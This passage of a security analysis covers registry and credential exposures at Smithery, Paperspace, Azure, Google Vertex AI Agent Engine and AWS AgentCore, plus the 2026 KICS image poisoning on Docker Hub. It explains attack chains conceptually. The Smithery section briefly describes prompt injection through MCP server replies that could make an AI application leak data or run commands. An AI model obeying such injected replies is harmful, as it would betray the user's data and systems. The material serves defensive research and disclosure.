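| Oliveira and Fiser | 2024 or early 2025 | 8,817 | 6,259, from responses |
| Independent researcher they cite | By the same date | 4,569 | 3,719, by pushing |
| Ferry and Valadon | By 2025 | About 4,500 | No count |

These figures do not show a trend. Trend Micro says the number of exposed registries doubled after 2023, but its earlier research covered only registries hosted with cloud providers, and Dahlmanns and colleagues had already found almost as many in 2022. Their count then fell by 30% in five days, while the number of repositories fell by less than 5%, so the registries that disappeared must have held few repositories. Ferry and Valadon's 4,500 registries contained about 75,000 repositories, close to the 77,900 in the second 2022 scan. The number of registries found depends heavily on how and when somebody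 scans, and some of them are presumably abandoned tests that nobody pulls from.

Hugging Face's registry was internal, so a scan of this kind would not have found it. GitGuardian's figures for a related mistake suggest that internal registries may be less well protected than these. Of the internal code repositories it monitored, 32.2% contained a password or other secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The company suspects that developers take less care when they believe outsiders cannot get in, but a platform that builds customers' code has already let outsiders in.

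## Smithery: a registry login that also controlled the servers

Smithery hosts servers that connect AI applications to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for requesting data or actions from other software. For example, a chatbot that needs to search the web can send the query to an MCP server, which passes it to a search company and returns the results. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked passwords, obtained Smithery's registry login by submitting their own server. The login also let them run commands on other people's servers.

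Many MCP servers run on a user's own computer, and some companies run one for their own product. GitGuardian calls Smithery's approach a hybrid because Smithery runs servers that users would otherwise have to host themselves. This saves users work but puts thousands of unrelated servers in one company's cloud account.

### A build setting that pointed outside the customer's files

To publish a server, a developer gives Smithery a code repository containing the program, a Dockerfile and a configuration file. The configuration file specifies the build context, the folder whose contents the Dockerfile's instructions can read. Smithery documented this setting as a path relative to the configuration file. The path would normally lead to a folder inside the repository, but Smithery did not check that it did. The researchers named a folder outside the repository, and Smithery's builder copied everything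 in that folder into their build.

The chosen folder had to contain the researchers' own Dockerfile, and the account running the build needed permission to read every file in the folder. In practice, that meant a folder somewhere above the repository. The top of the filesystem did not work, so the researchers could not read the whole machine this way. The folder directly above the repository was the build account's home directory, where programs keep their settings and saved logins. The researchers' first build sent them a list of the files there, and their second sent them the contents of the file in which Docker saves registry logins.

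A stronger build sandbox would not have stopped this, because Smithery's own builder put the files inside the sandbox. The builder has to work out which folder the setting really refers to and refuse anything outside the customer's repository.

### Why the login was in a file

Docker's command-line tool saves a builder's registry login. Unless the operator sets up a separate credential store, Docker saves the login in a configuration file in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a password. Docker's documentation describes this as less secure than using a credential store. Operators can also use credential helpers, which are separate programs that supply the login for a particular registry.

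A credential helper would have kept the login out of the file that GitGuardian took, but GitGuardian might still have obtained it, since any secrets the helper stored in the same home directory would also have gone into the build. The arrangement described for Spaces is safer because the machine that runs customers' instructions has no registry credential.

### One token for the registry and the machines

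Smithery ran its customers' servers on Fly.io, a cloud company that rents out virtual machines and hosts a registry for their images. Fly.io's *fly auth docker* command adds this registry to Docker's saved logins so that a customer can push images. In the Fly.io forum thread *Should every App have entries in the Registry?*, a user found which file the command writes to. GitGuardian later read Smithery's copy of that file.

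The registry has no separate password. A reply in another thread, *Deploying remix/run blues-stack app, docker/login-action@ fails*, advises a customer to enter "x" as the username and their Fly.io API token as the password. GitGuardian published the first few characters of Smithery's saved login, and they decode to the same "x" followed by the opening characters of a standard Fly.io access token.

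Fly.io also accepts its access tokens at the Machines API, which customers use to start, stop and change their virtual machines. According to the reference page *Execute Command*, running a command on a machine requires an ordinary access token. As GitGuardian explains, tokens for pushing images and tokens for controlling machines differ only in their permissions, and Smithery's token had permission for both.

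The researchers used the token to list the 3,243 apps in Smithery's organization, Fly.io's term for a group of apps under one owner. Most were customers' MCP servers, and some were parts of Smithery's own service. The researchers then ran a harmless command on one of the servers to see which user account it would run under. It ran as root, the administrator account.

Some part of Smithery needed a token this powerful, because the company created and managed servers for thousands of developers. When Fly.io announced *Org Scoped Tokens*, which cover every app in an organization, it suggested, among other uses, managing machines that run users' workloads. The mistake was to leave such a token where a customer's build could read it. The home directory also contained logs from Fly.io's command-line tool, so the builder may have been launching the servers as well as pushing their images. If so,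 a narrower token would have broken the builder until Smithery moved the launching elsewhere.

Other hosts also combine the two kinds of access. DigitalOcean's *doctl registry docker-config* (2026) warns that the registry login file its tool generates contains an API token that gives access to the customer's account. By default, the registry credentials in that file are read-only but never expire.

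### Why an attacker would not need to poison an image

An attacker who poisons an image has to wait for a machine to fetch it. On Fly.io, pushing a new image does not change a machine already running. According to *Machines*, a customer switches it to the new image with a separate update request, which restarts the machine. An attacker who could only push images would therefore have needed Smithery to deploy the altered one.

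The holder of Smithery's token could skip all of this and run commands on a live server. Checks on images would not have detected those commands. If Smithery had compared the images in its registry with a record of what it had built, they would all have matched. A signature check at startup would also have passed, because each server had started from its genuine image.

Replacing the image would still have had one advantage for an attacker, because the change would survive a restart. A stopped Fly.io machine returns to its original state when it starts again, which erases most changes made by running commands on it. But an attacker could have replaced the image without touching Smithery's registry. The update request accepts an image from any registry the machine can pull from, so an attacker with permission to make that request could have pointed a customer's server at an image in their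 own public repository. GitGuardian does not report trying this, but a token that could run commands as root on the machines could probably update them too.

GitGuardian does not report pushing an image to the registry either. The builder presumably used the login to push images, but the login's permission to push is still an inference. This uncertainty matters less than it did at IBM, because the researchers had already shown that they could control a server without that permission.

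### What the servers' users stood to lose

Many MCP servers act for a user on another service. To do this, they need the user's API key, a secret string that the service accepts in place of a login. According to the May 2025 version of Smithery's *Session Configuration*, an application put the user's settings, which sometimes included API keys, in the web address it used to connect to a server. Smithery recommended saving sensitive keys in a profile instead.

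The researchers recorded the traffic arriving at one hosted server and found, in a client's request, a key for Brave, which runs a search engine. GitGuardian does not say whether the request came from a member of the public or from its own testing. Either way, the capture showed that whoever controlled the server could read the keys sent to it.

According to Smithery's *Data Policy*, the company did not store the configuration data that users passed to hosted servers. If that was accurate, an intruder could not have copied a database of old keys and would have had to capture keys as users connected, which the policy could not prevent. Smithery's *Session Configuration* now lists web addresses and HTTP headers (fields sent alongside a web request) as the two ways to send settings to a remote server. Headers keep keys out of addresses, which ordinary logs often record, but they give little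 protection against an intruder on the server, because the server still has to receive the key to use it.

A stolen key can also keep working after the break-in ends. GitGuardian found that most MCP servers rely on long-lived API keys rather than OAuth, a system in which a user grants an application limited access that can be withdrawn. GitGuardian notes that OAuth also has risks, citing an attack earlier in 2025 that targeted the OAuth credentials the software company Salesloft stored for its customers.

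A language model reads whatever an MCP server returns, so an attacker could also have put hidden instructions in the servers' replies, a technique called prompt injection. The AI application might then have leaked private information or run commands on the user's computer, depending on what else it could do. GitGuardian based this warning on earlier research and did not test the attack at Smithery.

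GitGuardian's researchers listed 3,243 apps, ran commands on at least one server and published one captured key. These results support a narrower claim than the one in GitGuardian's summary, which says the flaw "compromised thousands of AI servers". It is reasonable to infer that the researchers could have accessed the other servers too, because all of them belonged to the same organization and the token covered all of it. GitGuardian also estimates that the secrets of thousands of users, for hundreds of services, could have leaked. That estimate is much rougher, because nobody reported counting how many servers were in use or how many received a key.

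### Five days from discovery to fix

GitGuardian found the path flaw on June 10, 2025. On June 13 it had a complete demonstration and reported the problem to Smithery, which acknowledged the report the same day. Smithery deployed a partial fix and replaced the stolen key on June 14, then completed the fix on June 15. GitGuardian published its account on October 15.

Replacing the key made the stolen copy useless. But as at SAP, the new key was safe only if outsiders could no longer read it, and GitGuardian does not describe what the partial fix covered.

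GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaw, and French (2025), in *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*, reports the same. Neither account explains who searched for such evidence or which logs they used. As at IBM, traffic from an intruder with a valid credential could have looked ordinary. Replacing Smithery's token did not cancel the users' own API keys, so any keys an intruder had collected would have kept working until the users replaced them.

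In January 2026, Smithery (2026) announced that it was rebuilding its hosting platform "from the ground up" and that servers on its free plan would go offline after March 1 unless their owners paid or hosted them elsewhere. The company blamed architectural constraints that hurt the quality of its service and did not mention the break-in. The announcement does not describe how the new platform builds images or where it keeps its registry login.

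### Whether Fly.io now offers a registry-only token

At least one Fly.io customer, daansk44, had asked for a token that would let an automated pipeline push new images and do nothing else. In the undated forum thread *Limit the permissions of a token*, daansk44 was told that a token carried all the permissions of the user who created it.

Fly.io has since added narrower tokens. By July 2026, its guide, *Access tokens*, offered these:

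| Token | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Organization | Managing every app in one organization |
| Read-only organization | Reading the organization and its resources |
| App deploy | Managing one app, plus some organization-wide network functions |
| SSH | Remote login to one app's machines |
| Command | Running commands on one app's machines, all of them or only a chosen few |

None of them is limited to the registry. Tokens also last 20 years unless the customer chooses a shorter period.

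Customers can narrow a token further, because Fly.io uses a design called a macaroon. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions, and its holder can add to the list but cannot remove anything from it. If the original token allows a set of actions *P*, and each restriction allows a set *R*, the token's remaining permissions are whatever all of them allow:

permissions = *P* ∩ *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

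The command *fly tokens attenuate* adds restrictions to a token. The restrictions Fly.io published in its software package *flyio* (2024) can limit a token to particular apps, machines, storage volumes or commands, among other things, but none is named for the registry. *Fly.io Token Attenuation Examples* shows how to make a token that can only read an app and one that can only perform named operations, but it has no example for pushing images.

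A customer might still find a combination that permits a push and blocks control of the machines. Fly.io's developers considered something similar in *Attenuate tokens for remote builds*, a proposed change to their command-line tool that would limit the tokens sent to builders and to the registry to the minimum permissions they need. The change would help customers who build through the tool, but it would not create a registry-only token that a company such as Smithery could request.

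According to a forum reply in *Team members cannot create read-only org tokens (but regular org tokens work)*, Fly.io also did not yet have a comprehensive permissions system and could not stop ordinary team members from creating tokens with full control of an organization.

Smithery could have protected its other customers without waiting for a registry-only token, by giving each build a token limited to that developer's app. Fly.io already supported this restriction by April 2024, more than a year before the break-in. The researchers could still have stolen such a token, but they could have used it to run commands only on their own server, where their code was already running. A registry-only token covering the whole organization would have been worse for the other customers, because it would have blocked the commands but could have left all their images open to replacement.

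App tokens do leave one gap, because they can also manage connections to the organization's private network, which deployments depend on. In the part of the app list that GitGuardian published, a customer's server and one of Smithery's own apps were both on a network named "default". Someone with a stolen app token might have been able to join that network and contact both, but would still have needed a flaw or a missing login to take over either one.

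## GPU containers at DigitalOcean Paperspace and Azure

The registry login that GitGuardian took from Smithery was Smithery's own, but many platforms also hold their customers' logins, because a customer who keeps a private image in an outside registry has to give the platform a way to pull it. Researchers reached such logins at DigitalOcean's Paperspace and at a GPU version of Microsoft's Azure Container Instances, both of which run customers' containers on GPUs. At Azure, they also gained write access to a registry that the service itself used.

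### Why Paperspace holds its customers' registry logins

Paperspace customers can deploy a ready-made image, a public image or their own private image. For a private image, DigitalOcean's *How to Use Custom Containers in Gradient Deployments* instructs the customer to save a registry login in the team's settings, name it, and put that name beside the image in the app's configuration. (Gradient is Paperspace's software for running models.) According to DigitalOcean's *How to Use Container Images for Paperspace Deployments*, the platform pulls the image from the customer's registry each time it starts another copy of the app.

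Paperspace therefore has to keep the login in a usable form, because it must send the real password to Docker Hub or Google whenever traffic rises, with no customer there to type it in. A website that only checks passwords can store hashes of them instead.

DigitalOcean's *Container Registries*, a reference for developers whose software manages Paperspace accounts, shows that software can send Paperspace a registry password. The documented replies sensibly leave the password out, so someone who stole a customer's Paperspace key could not simply request it. An intruder in the cluster could get the password more easily, because the cluster needs it to pull the image.

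### From one container to the cluster's secrets

The researchers reached Paperspace's cluster through CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, software that gives containers access to a machine's GPUs. When a container starts, the toolkit attaches certain files to it from the node's side, before the container's usual restrictions apply. In September 2024, Wiz discovered that the toolkit checked all the file locations first and then attached the files one at a time. With a specially prepared image, attaching one item changed where the next location led, and the toolkit attached the node's entire filesystem. An attacker only needed to choose the image, as any customer of a container service does.

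The node's files were read-only at that point. Wiz found a way around this, but read access was enough to steal credentials. Ben-Sasson and Riancho, the two Wiz researchers who presented the Paperspace case in 2025, searched the files and found credentials for the Kubernetes cluster, which they used to list its 727 nodes. Then, as Wiz's researchers had done at IBM, they took the name of a pull secret from a workload's configuration and requested the secret. The workload was running their own test image, and the secret's name ended in a 36-character identifier that nobody could have guessed.

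That example used the researchers' own image, so it doesn't prove that they could read anyone else's secrets, but other sources suggest they could. Ben-Sasson and Riancho list customers' secrets, source code and models as the outcome of the attack. Black Hat's *Breaking Out of The AI Cage* (2025), a summary of a talk that used DigitalOcean and Replicate as case studies, reports that in some cases the escape was enough to prove access to other tenants' data, including credentials. An AI-generated summary of a 2025 talk by Ben-Sasson describes access to the models, secrets and code of all Paperspace's tenants.

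None of these sources gives the number of customers or credentials. The figure of 727 is for machines, and one customer may use many of them or share one with others. Kubernetes can restrict a node's identity to reading the secrets of workloads on that node, in which case a thief using that identity would get only the secrets of customers who shared the machine. Ben-Sasson and Riancho call the credentials they found "strong" but do not identify the account behind them.

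### What a stolen customer login opens

An attacker who has a customer's registry login can sign in from their own computer and download the image just as a node would, without going through Paperspace. They can then unpack the image to get the app's code and any model weights inside, so they don't need to find the GPU running the model. The same login may also give access to images that the customer never deployed on Paperspace.

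Ben-Sasson and Riancho do not report trying to push an image with any customer's login. Whether a given login could push depends on what the customer entered, and DigitalOcean's guide, which the company last checked in November 2025, does not ask for a login limited to pulling:

| Customer's registry | What the guide asks for | Could a thief push with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub | Username and password | Yes, wherever the account can push |
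| DigitalOcean | API token | If the token allows it |
| GitHub | Personal access token | If the token allows it |
| Google | Service account key | If the service account has the right |
| Azure | Service principal ID (an identity for software) | If the identity has the right and the thief has its password |

The Docker Hub instructions are the riskiest. The customer logs in with a username and password to push the new image, and also enters a Docker Hub password in the form for connecting the registry to Paperspace. A customer who followed the guide literally would have given Paperspace the same password they used for pushing.

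Paperspace's *Container Management*, an older page, suggested entering an access token in the password field. This was better advice, because a customer can cancel a token without changing the account's password and can often make it read-only. But Paperspace did not tell customers to set that limit, so some of the logins in the cluster could probably push images, though nobody has published how many.

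Paperspace lets customers test a registry connection, but the test only shows whether the connection succeeded, with an error message if it failed, so a login with too many permissions, like Alibaba Cloud's, would pass.

Suppose a company keeps twelve private images under one Docker Hub account, and runs one on Paperspace and eleven on its own servers. A thief with the account's password could replace all twelve. If the company refers to the Paperspace image by the tag "latest", as DigitalOcean's examples do, Paperspace could pull the altered version the next time it starts a copy of the app. The other eleven would run on the company's servers, which have no connection to DigitalOcean.

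DigitalOcean would have little chance of noticing, because the thief would push images straight from their own computer to Docker Hub. To Docker, the thief would look like a customer using the correct password. SAP AI Core's customers faced the same danger.

### Patching the node does not cancel the logins

Ben-Sasson and Riancho report that they worked with NVIDIA, DigitalOcean and Replicate to fix the problems. NVIDIA's first patch, in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit, was incomplete, and version 1.17.4 completed the fix. Wiz later found another flaw, affecting versions up to 1.17.7, that let attackers escape from containers.

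Wiz found that the first flaw also affected gVisor, a Google sandbox designed to isolate containers more strictly. It recommends that providers assume such flaws exist and put at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, between customers. A virtual machine would make it harder to get from one customer's container to another's secrets, but it would not help a customer whose login an intruder had already copied.

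Only the customer or the company running the registry can cancel that login, and the customer first has to know that it was exposed. Ben-Sasson and Riancho do not mention whether DigitalOcean asked customers to replace their stored logins. If Wiz was the only party to use the flaw at Paperspace, replacing them would have been just a precaution. But it can be hard for a provider to establish that nobody else used it, because copying a secret leaves the original in place and every app keeps working.

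### The same flaw at Azure

The NVIDIA flaw gave Wiz much less access at Azure. According to the AI-generated summary of the 2025 talk, the researchers escaped from their container in Azure Container Instances but could not access other tenants. The official description of Ben-Sasson's SecTor talk attributes the differences between providers to how they designed and secured their services, since the flaw was the same at each.

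One likely reason is that Azure ran each customer's containers on a separate virtual machine, an arrangement that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described in 2021. Someone who escaped from a container onto that machine would find no other customer's containers there.

The GPU version appears to have worked in a similar way. Microsoft's Chinese-language guide to deploying GPU containers, *部署使用 GPU 資源的容器執行個體*, told customers to expect a wait of eight to ten minutes while Azure set up a GPU virtual machine. A container placed on a machine already running other customers' containers would not need that wait.

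However, even when each customer has a separate machine, the machines still depend on shared registries and on shared software that manages the cluster. Unit 42 had found a way for one customer of Azure Container Instances to attack others despite this separation. The researchers in the later Azure case also went through shared components.

### From reading an image to writing to a registry

According to the Black Hat Asia summary, the researchers began the later attack from one isolated container in the GPU service. A misconfiguration exposed the image of a highly sensitive internal Kubernetes component, which effectively gave them the component's source code. They found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in that code and combined them with other Kubernetes techniques to steal credentials for other tenants' private registries. They then extended their access until they could write to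 the production registry.

That summary is the fullest written account of the attack. The speakers do not appear to have published slides, and Microsoft does not appear to have published its own description of the flaws. Ben-Sasson's June 2026 talk on registry poisoning, which was recorded, also covered Azure. According to an AI-generated review of that talk, the researchers used a backslash in a web address to get past a proxy and reach the cluster across tenants.

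This fits the title of the Black Hat Asia talk, which refers to normalization and "URL quirks". Normalization converts different spellings of an address into one standard form. If a proxy and the server behind it normalize an address differently, the proxy can approve a request that appears to be for a customer's own data, while the server treats it as a request for something else. The two talks probably describe the same flaw, but the published descriptions do not confirm it.

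Read access to a provider's internal images can be a serious risk even without the ability to replace them. At IBM, the researchers could only pull images, but passwords in those images led them to the build servers. IBM could have prevented this by keeping passwords out of its images. That would not have been enough at Azure, where the useful content was the program itself. A node has to receive the program to run the image, so the provider must control who else can pull it.

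A provider should not rely on keeping its code secret. Anyone can read the Kubernetes code, and Microsoft would have needed to fix the two Azure vulnerabilities even if no outsider had seen the image. But an attacker who has the code can look for flaws on their own computer, out of the provider's sight. Without the code, they have to send trial requests to a live service and learn from the responses, and the provider may notice these requests, as IBM did.

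The published summary does not explain how the researchers got from other tenants' credentials to the production registry. They may have found a credential that the service used to pull its own images but that could also push, as at Alibaba Cloud. In that case, Microsoft could have stopped them by removing push access. Or they may have taken over a system that needed push access to publish images, which would have been harder to fix. The summary does not report that they replaced an official image.

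The stolen tenant credentials carried the same risk outside Azure as Paperspace's did. Microsoft had reasonably advised GPU customers to copy public images into a private Azure registry to make their deployments more reliable, but customers who did so had to give the service access to that registry. If a customer had granted only the AcrPull role, a thief could have copied images but not replaced them. A password with push rights would also have let the thief replace them. The summary does not specify which type of credential the researchers stole.

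### Why Microsoft retired the service

Microsoft retired GPU support in Azure Container Instances on July 14, 2025, shortly after the researchers disclosed the vulnerabilities, according to the Black Hat Asia summary. That disclosure must have been a private report to Microsoft, because TechIntelPro gives the conference dates as April 21–24, 2026, nine months after the retirement.

The order of events suggests that the report contributed to the decision, but Microsoft gives no reason in its notice, and the service may have been near its end anyway. Its documentation still described GPU support as a preview, and the only GPU it offered was NVIDIA's V100, in NCv3 virtual machines. Microsoft set September 30, 2025 as the general retirement date for those machines, eleven weeks after the GPU container service closed. It kept them running longer in some regions, including until February 2026 in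 West Europe, where the container service had also been available. The aging hardware therefore does not fully explain the July date, though Microsoft may have wanted customers to move early.

The NVIDIA test was good evidence that an attacker who escaped onto an Azure node would be stuck there, but it did not test the shared software that managed those nodes. Ben-Sasson's talk comparing the three providers, on July 1, 2025, used Azure as the example of good isolation. The GPU service closed thirteen days later. If the Black Hat Asia summary has the order right, Microsoft had probably already received a report of the other route, through which one customer could steal other customers' registry credentials.

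Closing the GPU service removed one way in, but Azure Container Instances continued to run containers without GPUs, so Microsoft would still have needed to remove the unintended write access to the production registry and check the images already there for changes. Any customer credentials an intruder had copied would also have outlasted the service. Microsoft's retirement notice does not mention stored registry credentials.

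## Google Vertex AI Agent Engine: internal images that could be read but not replaced

The researchers who gained write access at Azure started from an internal image they should not have been able to read. In 2026, Unit 42 found that customers of Google's Vertex AI could also read some of Google's internal images. Google told Unit 42 that the identity its researchers had used could not change production images.

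Agent Engine runs customers' AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to call. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes the research, and The Hacker News covered it on March 31, 2026, in *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts*. Google renamed the service Agent Runtime three weeks later.

### An identity that the agent's code can use

Google Cloud groups customers' resources into projects, each with its own permissions. Google's services often have to act inside a customer's project, so Google creates and manages an account for them to use, called a service agent. Each project with agents on Agent Engine has its own service agent, and by default all the project's agents run under it.

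Programs on Google's cloud normally get their credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that gives a program a token for the identity it runs under. Unit 42 wrote an agent with a tool that requested this token, so any call to the agent returned the service agent's token in the reply. The researchers did not have to escape from a container or exploit a software flaw.

Google has since changed the deployment process, and Unit 42 warns that its published code may no longer work. But agents can still contact the metadata service. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* includes a step in which customers who supply their own containers deploy a small agent that requests a project number from that service.

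Shparaga and Hasson, two researchers at the security company XM Cyber, had obtained the same token by January. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes how they hid code in an agent's currency-conversion tool, which required only permission to update that agent. Google told them that the service was "working as intended". That answer is defensible for the customer's own project, since an agent can use everything its service account can use, according to Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*.

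The registry access is harder to explain this way. Shparaga and Hasson list what the service agent could do by default in a customer's project, including reading chat sessions and stored files, but the list includes no registry permissions. Google may have granted those separately, in its own project. If so, a customer who reviewed the service agent's role would not have found them.

### What the token opened in Google's registry

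While Unit 42's agent was deploying, the logs recorded the addresses of private repositories in Artifact Registry, Google's registry service. The researchers used the token to download images from these repositories, including images at the core of Reasoning Engine, the software behind Agent Engine. They could also list the repositories' contents, and found "numerous other restricted images" that way. Unit 42 does not say how many there were or report downloading them.

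The researchers also checked whether the repositories were simply open to everyone. The table shows these checks alongside their other attempts to reach Google's side of the service. (The tenant project is a project that Google manages and uses to run one deployed agent.)

| Target | Account | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted image repositories | Ordinary user | No access |
| Restricted image repositories | Service account from the customer's project | No access |
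| Restricted image repositories | Service agent | Could list and download images |
| Storage in the tenant project | Service agent | Could read files |
| Restricted storage bucket named in one of those files | Service agent | No access |
| Production images | Service agent | No reported attempt to push; Google says controls prevent changes |

The first three rows are good evidence that Google had restricted the repositories and that the service agent was allowed access. But the restriction kept out very few people, because anyone who can open and pay for a Google Cloud account can deploy an agent, which creates a service agent. Unit 42 tested only its own service agent, but Google presumably gave the others the same access, since the agents that other customers deploy need the same software.

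The service agent could not open the restricted bucket, so SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* overstates the result when it describes unrestricted access to the Google project that hosts Vertex AI.

Google needs an identity that can read these images to start customers' agents. By default, it builds a container for each agent during deployment, and it may use the service agent to fetch the base image. The customer's code then runs under the same identity, although the code doesn't need to pull images.

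For training and prediction jobs elsewhere on the platform, customers can choose the account their code runs under, but Google's default account pulls the images from Artifact Registry, and customers can't change that. A similar arrangement for agents could deny customers' code permission to read Google's images.

### What Google said about replacing images

Unit 42 asked Google's security team whether someone could modify or override the production base images. Google answered that "strong, non-overridable controls" prevent the service agent from altering them. Unit 42 concluded that the design blocks image poisoning between customers.

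One of the downloaded images was tagged "prod". If new agents start from whatever image that tag points to, an attacker who could move the tag might reach every customer who deployed an agent afterwards. Unit 42 does not say whether Agent Engine finds the image by tag or by digest.

Unit 42 demonstrated read access, but the only evidence that write access was blocked is Google's statement. The researchers do not report trying to push an image. Google's statement deserves some trust because Google, unlike outsiders, can inspect its own access rules. But a provider's records can be wrong, as IBM's were about its registry key, so a refused push would have been stronger evidence.

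Google's assurance is also narrow, covering only one identity and the production images. Google's release pipeline must still be able to publish new versions, and the assurance does not cover the files that go into them, which were the weak point at IBM. Unit 42 did try one comparable target, a restricted bucket that a Dockerfile in the tenant project referred to and that held another copy of the build instructions. The service agent could not open it, which is a point in Google's favor, although this was only one bucket.

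Google has not explained what the controls are. The simplest possibility is that it gave the service agent permission to read but not to write. That would block a push, but an administrator could later grant write permission, so "non-overridable" suggests an additional control.

One candidate is a deny policy, a rule that removes permissions whatever else an administrator has granted. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes such policies for customers' agents. The result is

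permissions = granted − denied

If an engineer mistakenly gives write permission to a service agent that has read permission, a deny policy on writing still limits the agent to reading. The protection then depends on who can edit the policy.

The same page describes principal access boundaries, which limit the resources an identity can use regardless of its other permissions. These fit the evidence less well because a boundary that excluded the registry would normally have blocked the downloads too.

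Google could also have put the control in the registry. It might serve agents from a copy that only the release pipeline can update, or block anyone from moving an existing production tag. A signature check before launch would stop a replacement image from running but would not prevent someone from pushing it.

### How much reading alone gives an attacker

The downloaded images were Google's platform images, so reading them did not expose other customers' code or models. Read access also did not let the researchers change what anyone else ran. The finding is therefore much less serious than the write access at Alibaba Cloud or SAP.

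Unit 42 stresses the exposure of proprietary code, which could help someone looking for flaws. Some of that code was probably already visible to customers. If Google builds agents' containers on the Reasoning Engine images, as the image names suggest, a customer's agent can read many of the same files from inside its own container. Downloading the images also reveals their build history and any files that a later layer deleted.

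The list of other images may be more useful to an attacker, because some of them may belong to parts of the service where customers' code never runs. The list included when entries were created and last updated. An attacker could use these dates to look for software that Google had stopped maintaining and check it for known vulnerabilities, though an old image is a danger only if Google still runs it.

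Wiz found passwords in IBM's images, but Unit 42 does not report finding any in Google's. The Dockerfile from the tenant project contained the names of internal projects and storage buckets. These are much less useful than passwords, and the researchers could not access the restricted bucket even though they knew its name.

Nobody has reported finding a way from Google's images to write access, as researchers did at Azure.

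### Google's response and the default identity

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can do. It also recommended that customers replace the service agent with their own service account, limited to the permissions the AI agent needs. By default, a malicious or hijacked agent could read every storage bucket in the customer's project, and a narrower account would prevent that.

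Replacing the default service agent does not protect Google's registry, because customers choose which account to use. An attacker can open a project, keep the default service agent and deploy an agent that collects the service agent's token. Only Google can prevent this, by removing the service agent's read access or by running customers' code under another identity. Unit 42 and SecurityWeek do not report that Google did either.

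The service agent is still the default in Google's setup instructions, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list no change to it through November 23, 2026. Google now recommends agent identity, which became generally available on April 22 and gives each agent its own identity instead of one shared across the project. Its initial permissions cover basic logging, calls to models, and the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes.

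Agent identity also makes a stolen token harder to use. Google ties the token to a certificate held in the agent's environment and rejects requests that use the token from anywhere else. According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Builder release notes*, this protection has been on by default since December 12, 2025, before either team of researchers published. But it applies only to agents whose owners chose agent identity. It also would not stop malicious code inside the agent's environment from using the token to do whatever the identity's permissions allow.

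### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: every image in one account

Unit 42 found a related problem in Amazon's AgentCore, but there the exposed images belonged to the customer. Amazon's starter toolkit, which deploys an agent with a few commands, creates an image repository for the agent and a role (the identity the agent runs under). By default, that role could pull images from every repository in the customer's AWS account, including those of software unrelated to AgentCore.

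The researchers used one agent's role to get a registry token, pulled another agent's image, and found the identifier of that agent's memory in one of the image's files. AgentCore keeps records of conversations in this memory. The default role could read and write the memory of any agent in the account if the caller knew its identifier. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes the identifier as the only barrier between agents' memories. An attacker who took over a harmless internal chatbot could therefore have read or altered a more sensitive agent's memory without replacing an image.

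Unit 42 does not report that the role could push images or pull them from another customer's account. In that respect the exposure was narrower than Google's, where a customer could read the provider's images. It could be worse for the customer, because the images held the customer's own code and the identifiers of its agents' memories. If a software company runs a separate agent for each of its clients in a single AWS account, the default role would let one client's agent pull another client's image.

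Unit 42 reported the problem on November 17, 2025. AWS told Unit 42 that the default roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation that they are for development and testing. AWS recommends that customers write a narrower role for each production agent, but, as at Google, the default permissions still apply to customers who don't replace them.

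## Write access in hostile hands in 2026: Docker Hub and Hugging Face

Most of the researchers in the earlier cases stopped once they had shown they could write to a registry. Two real intrusions occurred in 2026. In April, someone used a stolen login to replace images on Docker Hub, and in July, AI agents gained write access to some of Hugging Face's source code.

In the Docker Hub intrusion, the attacker had the login of a company that publishes a free security tool, and the people at risk were those who downloaded the tool. This was not an attack between tenants of an AI platform, but it shows what happens when someone uses a stolen push credential and how much work remains after the registry is fixed.

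### Two poisoned security scanners

Trivy and KICS are free scanners that developers use to find security problems in their software and configuration. Attackers compromised Trivy first. According to blog.stephane-robert.info, the attack began with a privileged token and a poorly controlled automated workflow on GitHub, a site where developers store code. It then spread to Trivy's releases, its tags and several of the channels that distribute it. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) adds that the attackers used stolen publisher credentials to push malicious images to Docker Hub.

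The next target was KICS, a tool from the security company Checkmarx that checks the files describing how to set up servers and cloud accounts. On April 22, 2026, at about 12:35 UTC, an attacker logged in to Docker Hub with valid Checkmarx credentials and pushed malicious images to the KICS repository. The attacker moved five existing tags to the new images: "latest", "alpine", "debian", "v2.1.20" and "v2.1.20-debian". The attacker also created two new tags, "v2.1.21" and "v2.1.21-debian", which looked like the next release.

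Anyone who pulled one of these tags got a scanner that still checked their files but also encrypted the results and sent them to the attacker's server, in traffic labeled as KICS telemetry (routine usage data). The results were worth stealing because configuration files often contain passwords and the names of internal systems. Users still got sensible reports, so they had little reason to suspect anything.

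Docker found that a small number of users had pulled the malicious images, and notified them. These users fetched the images after the swap, meeting a condition for poisoning that the researchers had mostly left untested. Docker does not say how many of them ran the scanner.

Docker's account suggests the attacker got the login by compromising a code editor extension, and Docker assumes the attack needed no previously unknown flaw. According to infosecge's *Checkmarx KICS, Round Two*, this was the second successful attack on Checkmarx's software supply chain in two months. In March, the same group compromised two of the company's automated GitHub workflows.

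### How Docker noticed

Docker was monitoring the KICS repository, and a new image there triggered a review about half an hour after it was pushed. Docker's staff found no matching release in the KICS source code. The image's provenance record listed a different source repository, created only a day before the push. Docker quarantined the KICS repository and began an investigation with Checkmarx and Socket, a company that analyzes malicious packages.

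Docker credits the detection to the combination of these signals and the unusual timing, with no single one being decisive. The attacker's extra tags may have made detection easier, because there was no genuine version 2.1.21. If the attacker had overwritten only "v2.1.20", Docker would have found a matching release and had to rely on the provenance and the timing.

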